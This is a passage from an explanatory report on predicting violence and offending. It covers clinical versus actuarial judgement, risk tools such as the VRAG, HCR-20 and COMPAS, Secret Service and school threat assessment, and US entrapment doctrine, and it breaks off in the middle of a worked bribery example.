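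One likely reason is that experts are inconsistent. A psychiatrist may treat heavy drinking as decisive in one case and barely consider it in the next, whereas a formula always gives it the same weight. Lewis Goldberg tested this explanation in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that weighted the test scores as the clinician seemed to. The formula was usually slightly more accurate than the clinician.

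Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes almost every week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it, since the injury is easy to verify and almost certain to keep him at home. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, he thought mental health professionals rarely had such clear evidence. A psychiatrist's impression that a prisoner feels remorse is hard to verify and not closely tied to what the prisoner will do. An expert who overrules a good formula because of such impressions will probably introduce more errors than she corrects.

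Later studies mostly supported Meehl, as he noted in a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 63 studies, experts were clearly better in 8, and there was little difference in the other 65. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, formulas were 13 percent more accurate. For violence and crime, the advantage was 17 percent, according to a summary by Palo Alto University.

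The evidence on offending specifically was weaker than these totals suggest. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues reported in 2021 that none of the systematic reviews they examined had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious flaws. Many studies treated a legal or administrative decision as an expert's prediction, although a judge may release someone for reasons other than low risk.

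Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, then collected 31 studies that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better. This result held after allowing for study quality, and across different populations and settings.

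### The Baxstrom patients

A 1966 court ruling led to a test of many expert judgements at once. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended, without the hearing that other people received before the state could commit them. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the US Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional. New York had to move 967 patients in a similar position to ordinary mental hospitals, although its doctors had considered them too dangerous to be there.

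Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza tracked the patients and found that only about 20 percent assaulted anyone over four years, in or out of hospital. The state sent about 3 percent back to a secure hospital. In a group of 121 patients discharged from the ordinary hospitals, nine were convicted of a crime during an average follow-up of two and a half years, and only one of those crimes was violent.

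This group of patients made it easier to show that doctors overpredict violence. Many were middle-aged or older after long confinement, and staff supervised those still in hospital. The state had also detained them partly through administrative routine, so not every case reflected a careful prediction. Even so, roughly four in five had not done what their confinement was supposed to prevent, and nobody would have found this out if the Court had ruled the other way.

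By the early 1980s, the psychologist John Monahan had concluded from this and similar studies that at most one in three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence came true. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* says that false positives like these discredited the old clinical assessments of dangerousness.

The courts were more tolerant of expert predictions. Before a Texas jury could sentence Thomas Barefoot to death for murdering a police officer, it had to decide whether he would probably commit further violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would, and one, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that two out of three such predictions were wrong. The Court nevertheless allowed the testimony in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), and Texas executed Barefoot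 in 1984. The Court reasoned that the defence could challenge the testimony and the jury could decide what it was worth.

Predictions of violence that are right one time in three can still be useful. If one in ten comparable prisoners becomes violent, the prisoners an expert flags with that accuracy have over three times the usual risk. But an expert with that record has no basis for telling a jury that he is certain a prisoner will be violent.

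### Building an actuarial tool

In 1993, Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey published the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), one of the first actuarial tools for predicting violence. They studied 618 men whom a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario had treated or assessed. The men had an average of about seven years in which they could reoffend, and 31 percent committed a new violent offence. The researchers compared about 50 facts from the men's files with this outcome and kept the 12 that together predicted it best.

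The points for each item come from comparing the reoffending rate of men with a given characteristic to the average of 31 percent. Each difference of 5 percentage points is worth one point. A man who was 26 or younger when he committed his offence scores +2, because such men reoffended at a rate about 10 percentage points above average, and a man who was 39 or older scores −5. Other items cover problems at primary school, separation from parents, marriage, alcohol, previous offences and failure on earlier conditional releases. The item with the largest range, from −5 to +12, is the score on a psychopathy checklist that a trained assessor completes.

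A diagnosis of schizophrenia scores −3 because the men at this hospital who had it reoffended less often than the others, many of whom had personality disorders. The score doesn't mean that schizophrenia makes people in general less violent.

The assessor adds up the points and looks up the total in a table like this one.

| Total score | Men in the original study | Committed a new violent offence within about seven years |
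|---|---|---|
| −22 or lower | 11 | 0% |
| −21 to −15 | 71 | 8% |
| −14 to −8 | 101 | 12% |
| −7 to −1 | 111 | 17% |
| 0 to 6 | 116 | 35% |
| 7 to 13 | 96 | 44% |
| 14 to 20 | 74 | 55% |
| 21 to 27 | 29 | 76% |
| 28 or higher | 9 | 100% |

The highest figure comes from only nine men. If the true reoffending rate for such men were 72 percent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all nine would reoffend.

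At first the tool's developers advised that clinicians could adjust its result slightly for facts that the 12 items left out. By 1998 they had withdrawn this advice and wanted actuarial methods to replace clinical judgement completely. They doubted that clinicians could recognise the exceptional cases, like Meehl's broken leg, in which they should overrule the formula.

### Structured professional judgement

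Many clinicians prefer a compromise between formulas and judgement. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (Skeem and Monahan, 2011) describes a continuum from completely unstructured to completely structured assessment, with several partly structured methods between them. The best known of these is the HCR-20, which lists 20 risk factors. Ten are historical, such as previous violence and employment problems. Five are clinical and describe the person's present state, such as active symptoms or lack of insight. Five concern risk management, such as whether the person will have workable plans and support after release.

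Assessors rate how far each factor is present, then judge the overall risk to be low, moderate or high. No total automatically puts someone in the high-risk group, and a man with few risk factors who is threatening to kill his wife can still get a high rating. In the 2013 version, assessors also consider why each factor matters for this person and imagine specific ways he might become violent. Because they use the same list, assessors consider the same evidence, but they can still combine it inconsistently.

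### How accurate the tools are

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, reviewed nine common tools in 73 samples with 24,847 people. Their main analysis treated a rating of moderate or high risk as a prediction that the person would offend. For the violence tools, including the VRAG and the HCR-20, the median positive predictive value was 41 percent and the median *negative predictive value* (the share of people rated low risk who did not go on to offend) was 91 percent.

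In a typical sample, 32 percent of people became violent. A moderate or high rating raised the estimated risk from this base rate to only 41 percent, while a low rating reduced it to 9 percent. The tools gave a moderate or high rating to 92 percent of the people who became violent, but also to 64 percent of those who didn't.

Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools could screen out people at low risk but should not be the only basis for deciding whether to detain someone. They also found that actuarial tools were no more accurate than structured judgement. The second finding complicates Meehl's argument because it suggests that much of a formula's advantage over unaided experts may come from making everyone consider the same relevant facts.

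More recent reviews give similar results. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covered 50 studies of 10,460 patients discharged from secure hospitals. The pooled AUC for violent reoffending (.5 is chance) was .69 for both the VRAG and the second version of the HCR-20. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) found that the revised VRAG had a pooled AUC of .72 for violence and .65 for sexual offences. It reported that the original tool also averaged .72 across more than 60 replications. After two decades of revision, the tool was simpler to score but not noticeably better at predicting violence.

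### Can a group's rate apply to one person?

Suppose a prisoner scores 15 on the VRAG. Of the 74 men in the original sample who scored in the same range, 55 percent reoffended. Critics object that this rate describes other men. By the usual calculation, the rate for such a group plausibly ranges from 44 to 66 percent. If the same kind of calculation treats the prisoner as a group of one, the range runs from under 10 to over 90 percent. The critics take this to show that the tool provides almost no information about him.

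But a single person either reoffends or doesn't, so the very wide range only reflects that nobody knows which. It gives no reason to treat him like a man from a group in which 8 percent reoffended. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (Grove, 2005) reviews Meehl's defence of applying group probabilities to individuals. Meehl and his colleagues illustrated it with Russian roulette. Someone forced to play once would choose a revolver holding one bullet over one holding five, even though the probabilities come from long runs of shots.

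Choosing which group to use is a harder problem. The prisoner belongs to the group of men who score 15, but if he is now 70, he also belongs to an age group that rarely commits violent crimes. Statisticians call the group whose rate a prediction relies on its *reference class*. Ideally, researchers would compare him with men who resemble him in every relevant way, but each added condition leaves fewer men from whom to estimate a rate.

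### Accuracy in new populations

A formula fits the people its designers studied better than it fits others, because some of the patterns in their data are due to chance. It may also fail to transfer because the new people or outcome are different. Au and colleagues report that two studies tested the revised VRAG on violence inside institutions and neither found it predictive, although earlier evidence supported using the original tool for that purpose. In a study of 525 women, the AUC for violence was .68, close to the result for men.

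A tool can have a good AUC even if the percentages in its table are wrong. The percentages are *calibrated* if, for example, about 55 percent of people with a stated risk of 55 percent reoffend. If people at every score in a new country reoffended at half the Ontario rate, the tool could still rank them just as well and keep the same AUC, but every percentage in its table would be double the true rate. In their review of 50 studies, Ogonah and colleagues found that only one reported calibration, and they judged 49 to be at high risk of bias.

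Researchers can re-estimate the percentages with local data, or build a new tool from a larger and more representative sample. *Prediction of reoffending risk in men convicted of sexual offences* describes tools that researchers developed from a large national cohort and then tested on an external sample, reporting calibration as well as AUC. Fazel and Wolf (2018), in *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, advise anyone choosing among the more than 200 available tools to check how the designers derived a tool and how well it has worked on people outside the original sample. These remedies are sensible, but they require each jurisdiction to collect its own outcome data.

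### Facts that can't change

Most of the VRAG's items are *static*, meaning nothing a prisoner does later can improve his score on them. One item uses his age at the time of the offence, so he gets the same points for it at 60 as at 25. A man who stops drinking, completes treatment and repairs his marriage may leave prison with the same total score he had on arrival.

Defenders reply that past behaviour predicts long-term reoffending well, and that assessors are poor at judging whether someone has changed. Ogonah and colleagues' results give them some support. The ten historical items of the HCR-20 had a pooled AUC of .72 on their own, compared with .69 for the full list. The two figures come from partly different studies and their margins of error overlap, so they don't show that the other items make predictions worse, but they give no sign that those items help.

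Static facts may be enough to decide which prisoners need the most supervision. They are much less useful for deciding when to release someone or what treatment to offer, because both decisions depend on what could change the risk. *Dynamic* factors, such as current drinking or symptoms, can at least reflect a change, but they go out of date quickly, so someone has to keep assessing them.

### The COMPAS dispute

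COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* places it in the actuarial tradition. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 45 percent of the Black defendants with no new offence on record as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of the white ones. It had rated 48 percent of the white defendants who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 28 percent of the Black ones.

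The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures were correct. Researchers including Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg then proved that a tool can't satisfy both standards of fairness if the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect.

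For example, suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 30 of 100 in group B. A tool labels each person high or low risk. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it labels high risk and 20 percent of those it labels low risk reoffend, so the labels are equally well calibrated for the two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High label, reoffend | 45 | 15 |
| High label, don't reoffend | 30 | 10 |
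| Low label, reoffend | 5 | 15 |
| Low label, don't reoffend | 20 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | 10 ÷ 70 = 14% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% |

Group A has more reoffenders, and each label means the same thing in both groups, so the tool has to give the high label to more of group A's members. Four in ten people with that label won't reoffend, so group A also gets more false positives. Since it has fewer non-reoffenders, a larger share of them get the high label.

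The general result follows from the definition of PPV. If *p* is a group's base rate, then *p* × sensitivity is the share of the group that the tool flags correctly. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people wrongly. Dividing by the share who don't reoffend gives

False positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a PPV of 1, when there are no false positives, and a sensitivity of 0, when the tool correctly flags nobody.

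Equalising the error rates replaces one kind of unfairness with another. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 70 percent in both groups, 73 percent of flagged people in group A would reoffend, but only 53 percent in group B. A judge who interpreted the flag the same way for both groups would then be too harsh on group B.

The result applies to any imperfect prediction, including a judge's own, so it is not a reason to return to unaided judgement. It also does not show that COMPAS is fair. ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on police and court records, which miss many crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same behaviour, the difference in base rates is partly due to policing. A tool could then predict arrests accurately while overstating how often Black defendants offend.

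### Many similar cases with known outcomes

Actuarial prediction needs records of many similar people, including what each of them went on to do. A parole board that never releases a certain kind of prisoner can't learn how many of those prisoners would have reoffended. The Baxstrom ruling happened to provide missing data of this kind.

The outcome also has to be fairly common. About 191 of the 618 men in the original VRAG study committed a new violent offence, which gave the researchers enough cases to work out which facts distinguished these men from the rest. If the outcome occurred in only one person in 10,000, the researchers would have to follow about 1.9 million people to find as many cases. Nobody has records like that for assassins or school attackers, so investigators who assess such threats have to work mainly from the details of each case.

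## How do investigators tell people who make threats from people who pose them?

A US Secret Service study counted 83 people who attacked, or came close to attacking, a prominent American public figure between 1949 and 1996. That is fewer than two a year, far too few to build a formula like the VRAG. Every year, police and security staff deal with thousands of people who show an unusual interest in a politician or celebrity, and almost none of them attack.

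*Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes making a threat from posing one. A person makes a threat by saying he will harm someone, but poses one only if he has, or is developing, the intention and capacity to do it. Whether someone has made a threat is therefore an unreliable way to judge whether he poses one, because many people who make threats never pose one and some who do pose one never threaten anyone.

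*Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998), a guide for police, gives the example of a prisoner serving several life sentences who writes to the governor promising to kill him. The prisoner is dangerous, but he can't reach the governor and may only want a transfer to another prison. In an example of the opposite kind, John Salvi told anti-abortion protesters in Massachusetts in 1993 that a man who had murdered a doctor was a hero. He threatened nobody in that conversation, but the protest's leader was worried enough to mention him to a police officer. At the end of 1994 he shot seven people at two clinics, killing two.

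### The Secret Service's study of assassins

Robert Fein, a psychologist, and Bryan Vossekuil, a Secret Service agent, ran the Exceptional Case Study Project, the study of the 83 people. They gathered court, medical and other records on all 83 and interviewed 24. Forty-three had carried out an attack. The others were "near-lethal approachers" who had, for example, bought a weapon and travelled to where they expected to find the target.

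None of the 43 attackers had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than one in ten of all 83 had threatened the target or told a law enforcement agency of a threat. But two-thirds had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack, usually to family, friends or colleagues, or in a diary.

Investigators can't conclude from these figures that threats are safe to ignore. Agents are likely to visit someone who threatens the president, and they may stop him before he gets close enough to be counted in the study. Fein and Vossekuil accept that prompt responses may have prevented some attacks. A threat can also be informative even if few attackers make one. Suppose that one person in 10 million will attack a public figure, that 8 percent of attackers threaten the target first, and that one harmless person in 10,000 makes a similar threat. Someone who makes a threat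 is then about 800 times more likely to attack than the average person, but the chance is still only about 1 in 12,500.

The researchers found no profile that fitted the attackers. Their ages ranged from 16 to 73, almost half had attended college, and few had been arrested for violent crimes, which many actuarial tools weight heavily. *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools*, by Reddy and Borum, similarly rejects profiling, automated scoring and guided professional judgement as ways to prevent planned school attacks.

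The 83 were more alike in what they did. Most had taken several of the practical steps an attack requires, such as choosing a target, finding out where the target would be, getting a weapon and studying the security. The idea had usually developed over weeks, months or years. Many considered more than one target, because they cared more about what an attack would achieve than about who the victim was. One man, jailed for trying to kill his target, said he would otherwise have voted for him. Arthur Bremer followed President Nixon to Ottawa in 1972, failed to get a shot at him, and shot the presidential candidate George Wallace instead.

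Motives seem to change over time. Many of the 83 wanted notoriety, but Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* reports almost no desire for fame in 56 later attacks. One of the researchers who updated the project wrote that account.

Researchers also disagree about the role of mental illness. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that it was rarely a key factor, since even most of the mentally ill attackers could plan. *Fixated Threat Assessment Centre*, a paper on a British unit that combines police and psychiatric staff, calls psychiatry central to the problem and suggests that American investigators had partly misread the study. The two positions can be reconciled. Almost half of the 83 people studied had a history of delusional ideas, a much larger share than in the general population, so delusions are relevant to risk. But someone with delusions may still be able to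 plan an attack, including buying a gun and finding out where a governor is speaking.

### Leakage before school attacks

*Leakage* means telling a third party about an intention to attack. Meloy (2011) cites an earlier study that ranked leakage among the most important clues before an adolescent's violent act.

After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, the Secret Service and the Department of Education studied 37 school attacks by 41 current or former students. The final report of this Safe School Initiative (2002) found that at least one other person knew about the attacker's idea or plan in 81 percent of the attacks, and more than one person knew in 59 percent. Those who knew were nearly always friends, classmates or siblings. Only 17 percent of the attackers had threatened their target directly.

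*Summary of USSS Study* (Deisinger, 2019) describes a second Secret Service study, which covered 41 attacks between 2008 and 2017. The gun control group Everytown cites the study's finding that someone knew of the plan in 77 percent of cases. Leakage helps only if the person who hears it tells someone who can act. In a survey of 3,756 high school students, 12 percent recalled being threatened at school in the previous month, but school authorities had heard about only 26 percent of the threats.

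### How an assessment works

One of the guide's examples begins with a man calling the police about a woman in his building. He has seen posters of a film actor covering her walls, and another tenant has told him that the woman said she and the actor would "both be dead in a week". The actor is due in the city for a dinner early the following week.

An investigator would start by checking the story, which is partly second-hand and may come from someone with a grudge. She would speak to the other tenant and look for records and receipts that confirm or contradict what people tell her. Fein and Vossekuil recommend asking about things that other evidence can confirm, and say it is seldom useful to ask relatives whether the woman is "the type" to attack someone.

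The investigator also needs to know what the woman wants. She may hope to die, to force a relationship with the actor, or to get help. Her reasons don't have to make sense to anyone else, because she will act on her own view of reality. To judge her capability, the investigator would ask whether she is organised enough to carry out a plan, can use a weapon, and could get to the dinner.

Evidence of planning matters most, so the investigator would look for a ticket to the dinner, questions about the actor's security, visits to his hotel, or an interest in past assassins. The guide recommends changing the starting assumption as such evidence accumulates. If the woman has only shown an unusual interest in the actor, the investigator presumes she is harmless and looks for evidence against that. If she has also sought a weapon, the investigator presumes she is a threat and looks for an innocent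 explanation.

Stress can lead a person from considering violence to planning it. More than half of the 83 had suffered a major setback in the previous year, such as a bereavement, a lost job or a public humiliation. The investigator would therefore ask about the woman's recent losses and any suicidal thoughts, and whether the people around her would discourage violence or tolerate it.

Fein and colleagues divide the evaluation into two stages. The investigator first considers whether the woman's behaviour is consistent with preparing an attack, then whether she is moving towards or away from one, and how fast. Giving away her possessions or making a will would suggest that an attack was close.

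If the investigator decides that the woman poses a threat, the next steps are to warn the actor's security staff and try to keep the woman from attacking. This might involve regular interviews, psychiatric treatment, help from relatives or, if she has broken the law, prosecution. But an interview can make matters worse. Someone who has written a single love letter to a celebrity might lose interest if left alone, but become more interested after a visit from the police. To close the case, the investigator has to explain why the woman once seemed dangerous and document what has changed.

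### Transient and substantive threats in schools

Threats are so common among children that a school could not treat each one as a possible attack. *The Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* cites a survey of 9,487 students in which more than half of secondary school boys and about 40 percent of girls said they had threatened someone with violence in the past year. Many American schools nevertheless adopted "zero tolerance" policies, under which they suspended students for any threat. ProPublica reported that police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old autistic boy after he said that his backpack, which contained a stuffed rabbit, would blow up.

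The psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia developed an alternative. A *transient* threat is a joke or a flash of anger with no lasting intent to harm, and an explanation or apology can usually resolve it. A *substantive* threat expresses an intent to harm that continues after the argument ends. "I'm gonna kill you" could be either, so a school team that includes an administrator, a mental health professional and a police officer considers the circumstances. Most cases are transient, and the administrator can settle some of these without the team. For a serious substantive threat, the team protects the potential victims, assesses the student's mental health and may begin a police investigation.

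*Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes a randomised trial in 40 schools. Twenty schools received training in the guidelines, and the other twenty waited a year for it. During that year, the schools learned of threats made by 201 students.

| What happened to students who made threats | Trained schools | Untrained schools |
|---|---|---|
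| Received counselling | 56% | 25% |
| Parents attended a conference | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Moved to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

The training clearly changed how schools responded. The trial couldn't show whether it reduced violence, because only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats. Researchers would need about 2,600 threats to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. They could not run a trial large enough to measure an effect on school shootings.

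Non-randomised studies also link the guidelines to fewer suspensions. Long-term suspensions fell by 52 percent in 23 high schools that adopted the guidelines and did not change in 26 that didn't. Among 1,795 Virginia schools, those using the guidelines had 19 percent fewer long-term suspensions. However, schools chose whether to adopt the guidelines, and those that did may already have wanted to suspend fewer students. Cornell's own team also did most of this research.

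Virginia now requires threat assessment teams in all its public schools. Cornell and Maeng (2020), in *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy*, report more than 12,000 cases in the 2017–18 school year. The student made no attempt to carry out the threat in about 97 percent of cases, and apparently none ended in serious injury. These results are reassuring about keeping such students in school, but they are little evidence of how well the teams distinguish serious threats from empty ones, because a team that called every threat empty would also have been right nearly every time. Also, 60 percent of the cases involved only threats of self-harm, which are a different problem from threats against others.

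### The TRAP-18 warning behaviours

J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, developed the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, for people who might commit terrorist attacks alone. It lists ten long-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance, and eight warning behaviours that suggest an attack may be near:

- *Pathway*: researching, planning or preparing an attack.
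- *Fixation*: a growing preoccupation with a person or cause.
- *Identification*: seeing oneself as a warrior or as the successor to earlier attackers.
- *Novel aggression*: a first act of violence, unrelated to the target, to test one's ability.
- *Energy burst*: a sudden increase in activity related to the target.
- *Leakage*.
- *Last resort*: a belief that violence is now the only option.
- *A directly communicated threat*.

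When Meloy and Paul Gill applied the list to 111 lone-actor terrorists in 2016, 70 percent showed at least half of the 18 items. Pathway behaviour was less common among those who succeeded than among those whom police had stopped. This may be because visible planning gets people caught, or because police record more about the plots they stop.

A small 2019 study made a more useful comparison, between attackers and people who had worried the security services but had not attacked. Pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort were all more common among the attackers. The researchers knew how each case had ended when they coded it, so the study does not show how well investigators would distinguish the two groups before an attack.

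### Does threat assessment work?

Most of the evidence comes from retrospective studies of attackers, which show how common a warning sign is among attackers but not how common it is among harmless people. According to Campus Safety's *10 Key Findings from the U.S. Secret Service's Targeted School Violence Report*, 80 percent of the school attackers in the 2019 study had been bullied and 71 percent had a disciplinary record. Both are common among students who never hurt anyone. Buying a gun and visiting the target's hotel are much rarer, which is a good reason to give planning more weight than personal history.

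Hindsight also makes planning look easier to notice than it was. Thomas Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, closely fitted the Secret Service's description. He had looked up Trump's and Joe Biden's events, searched for how far Lee Harvey Oswald had been from President Kennedy, and flown a drone near the rally site. But the FBI learned about the searches from his devices only after he died.

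Successes are even harder to count than failures. If an investigator intervenes and no attack follows, she can't know whether there would have been one otherwise. The Secret Service partly addressed this in 2021 by studying 67 foiled school attack plots. Some of the students had weapons and detailed plans, so it is hard to believe they would all have given up on their own, but nobody can say how many would have.

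Practitioners reply that they are trying to prevent violence, not to predict it. Fein and Vossekuil describe any prediction as conditional on circumstances, which the investigator can try to change. A false positive also does less harm if it leads to counselling than if it leads to prison. This is a strong defence when the response is mild. In Virginia, 84 percent of the assessed students stayed at their school, but the rest changed schools, studied at home or had some other outcome, such as hospital or jail.

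Critics worry that these harms fall mainly on Black and disabled students. The news organisation Searchlight New Mexico reported in 2019 that special education students made up under a fifth of Albuquerque's students but more than half of its threat assessments. Cornell and Lovegrove cite an earlier study in which special education students made a disproportionate share of threats, but schools did not suspend them at disproportionate rates. Cornell and Maeng found that schools referred Black students more often than white students, but disciplined the two groups at similar rates once a team had assessed them. Equal treatment after referral doesn't remove the disparity. If schools refer one group at twice the rate of another and suspend the same share of those referred, the first group still gets twice as many suspensions per student.

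Missed cases do more visible harm. In July 2024, Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Prevent, the British programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, had received three referrals about him between 2019 and 2021, the first after he searched for school shootings on a school computer. A review published in February 2025 concluded that officials had closed his case too early and given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. His interest in massacres and history of carrying knives were reasons to keep investigating, whether or not he fitted a category of terrorist.

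## What does a person's response to a staged temptation prove?

Threat investigators usually have to wait for a suspect to do something revealing. Undercover police can create an opportunity for crime and see whether the suspect takes it, much as Hartshorne and May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat. An officer might pose as a drug buyer or offer an official a bribe. Because the officer supplies the opportunity, the result should depend on the suspect's propensity, but it also depends on how tempting the offer is and how often the officer repeats it. Someone who would never have looked for such an opportunity may eventually give in.

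The law deals with this problem through the defence of *entrapment*, the claim that the government induced a crime the defendant would not otherwise have committed. Courts use two main tests. The *subjective* test is whether the defendant was predisposed, meaning ready to commit the crime before the government proposed it. The *objective* test is whether the police conduct would have induced an ordinary law-abiding person to commit it.

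### How the US Supreme Court chose the subjective test

In 1930, during Prohibition, an undercover agent visited a factory worker named Sorrells at home in North Carolina and twice asked him for liquor, but Sorrells provided none. After the two men talked about having served in the same army division in the First World War, the agent asked again. Sorrells went out and returned with half a gallon of whisky, which he sold to the agent for $5. In *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court ruled that the jury should have considered entrapment, because Congress could not have meant to punish "otherwise innocent" people whom officials had lured into crime. Justice Owen Roberts thought the defence should rest instead on courts refusing to try any crime that government agents had instigated, whatever the defendant was like.

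The Court took the same approach in *Sherman v. United States* (1958). An informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both men were apparently being treated for drug addiction. The informer said his treatment wasn't working and begged for help in finding drugs. Sherman refused, then avoided the subject, and finally gave in and supplied them, apparently without making a profit. A defendant who claims entrapment exposes his past to scrutiny, and Sherman had two drug convictions. But they were five and nine years old, and the Court held that they didn't prove he was ready to sell drugs when the informer approached him. It said judges must distinguish a trap for the "unwary innocent" from a trap for the "unwary criminal".

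The choice of test decided the outcome in *United States v. Russell* (1973). An undercover agent supplied a scarce ingredient to a group making methamphetamine, which included Russell, in return for half of what they produced. An appeals court threw out Russell's conviction because the government had participated too much in the crime. The Supreme Court restored it, five to four. The group had made the drug before the agent arrived and kept making it afterwards, and Russell conceded that a jury could find him predisposed. The majority saw no reason to free someone who had planned a crime just because the same inducement might have tempted an innocent person. According to the textbook chapter *Entrapment*, most scholars who have written on the subject still prefer the objective test.

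### Did the government find the disposition or create it?

Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines of photographs of nude boys in 1984. He testified that he had expected pictures of adults. The magazines were legal at the time, but within three months Congress made it a crime to receive child pornography by post. Postal inspectors found his name on the bookshop's mailing list. From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to him, posing as five organisations and a pen pal, asking about his sexual interests and condemning censorship. In 1987 each agency offered him illegal material, and he ordered from both. When agents searched his house, they found only the two magazines and what the government had sent.

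The Supreme Court overturned Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). The majority said that he was predisposed by May 1987, but that prosecutors had to prove his predisposition existed before the government first approached him and was not the product of its 26 months of letters. His earlier, legal purchase was weak evidence of this because many people stop buying something they want once it is illegal. His survey answers revealed his interests, but not whether he would break the law to satisfy them.

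Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied that Jacobson had received two offers and accepted both without hesitation. She thought the Court should judge his predisposition at the moment the government first suggested a crime, since the earlier letters had suggested nothing illegal. Otherwise, any official caught taking a bribe could claim that hearing about the money had created the wish to take it.

Much of the difficulty arose because the agencies made no offer at the start, so nobody knows how Jacobson would have responded to one before the letters began. McAdams (2007), in *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth*, points out that a few early refusals would have been powerful evidence that he was unwilling. The majority said that if he had promptly accepted a simple offer, he would probably have had no entrapment defence. O'Connor explained that the agents began with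 questionnaires because an unexpected offer of such material might have shocked an innocent person or reached a child. But each questionnaire made it harder to tell whether Jacobson's eventual order reflected an existing propensity.

### Willing but unable

In 1990, William Pickard, an orthodontist in Arkansas, advertised a Grenadan banking licence for sale in *USA Today*. He and Arnold Hollingsworth, a farmer, had set up an international finance company, but it had no customers. Several of Pickard's earlier businesses had also failed. A customs agent saw the advertisement and telephoned under a false name. In 1991, Pickard and Hollingsworth exchanged $200,000 of the agent's cash for bank transfers, believing that the money came from gun smuggling. A jury convicted them both.

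The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit acquitted both men by six votes to five in *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994). Chief Judge Richard Posner accepted that they were willing, but held that predisposition also has a "positional" side. A defendant's training, experience, occupation or acquaintances must put him in a position where a real criminal would probably have recruited him if the government had not. Posner imagined a man who says he would happily be a counterfeiter but doesn't know how. If government agents buy him a printer, hire his staff, leave him only a button to press and then arrest him, they have not removed a counterfeiter from society.

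Posner's "position" combines what this report calls capability and opportunity. Pickard could carry out the act itself, since anyone can wire money, but he lacked the financial skill and criminal contacts to get into the business. Posner did not excuse people who lacked only something easy to get. For example, someone who has planned a smuggling trip and needs a boat is still predisposed if an agent tells him where to buy one.

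Judge John Coffey, dissenting, thought the pair were much less innocent. Pickard had been the first to suggest splitting the cash into amounts too small to report to the authorities, and he later searched the agent for a recording device. This is good evidence that Pickard was willing to break the law, but it doesn't counter Posner's argument that no real criminal would have hired him.

Other courts have not widely adopted the positional requirement. McAdams reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected it. A Fifth Circuit panel applied it to a defendant named Brace, but the full court set that ruling aside and declined to address the requirement because Brace had not raised it. The Seventh Circuit returned to entrapment in *United States v. Mayfield* (2014), in which an informant had worked persistently to draw a colleague into a robbery. The court defined a predisposed person as someone who was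 ready and willing to commit the crime and probably would have done so without the government, or who wanted to but had not yet found the means. This definition comes close to treating predisposition as the probability that a person would offend in ordinary life.

### How the strength of the bait changes the result

Suppose every official in a city is eventually offered a $500 bribe, and nobody ever offers them more. Of 1,000 officials, 20 would accept $500. Another 30 would accept $5,000 but nothing much smaller, and another 150 would accept no less than $50,000. An undercover officer offers all 1,000 the same bribe.

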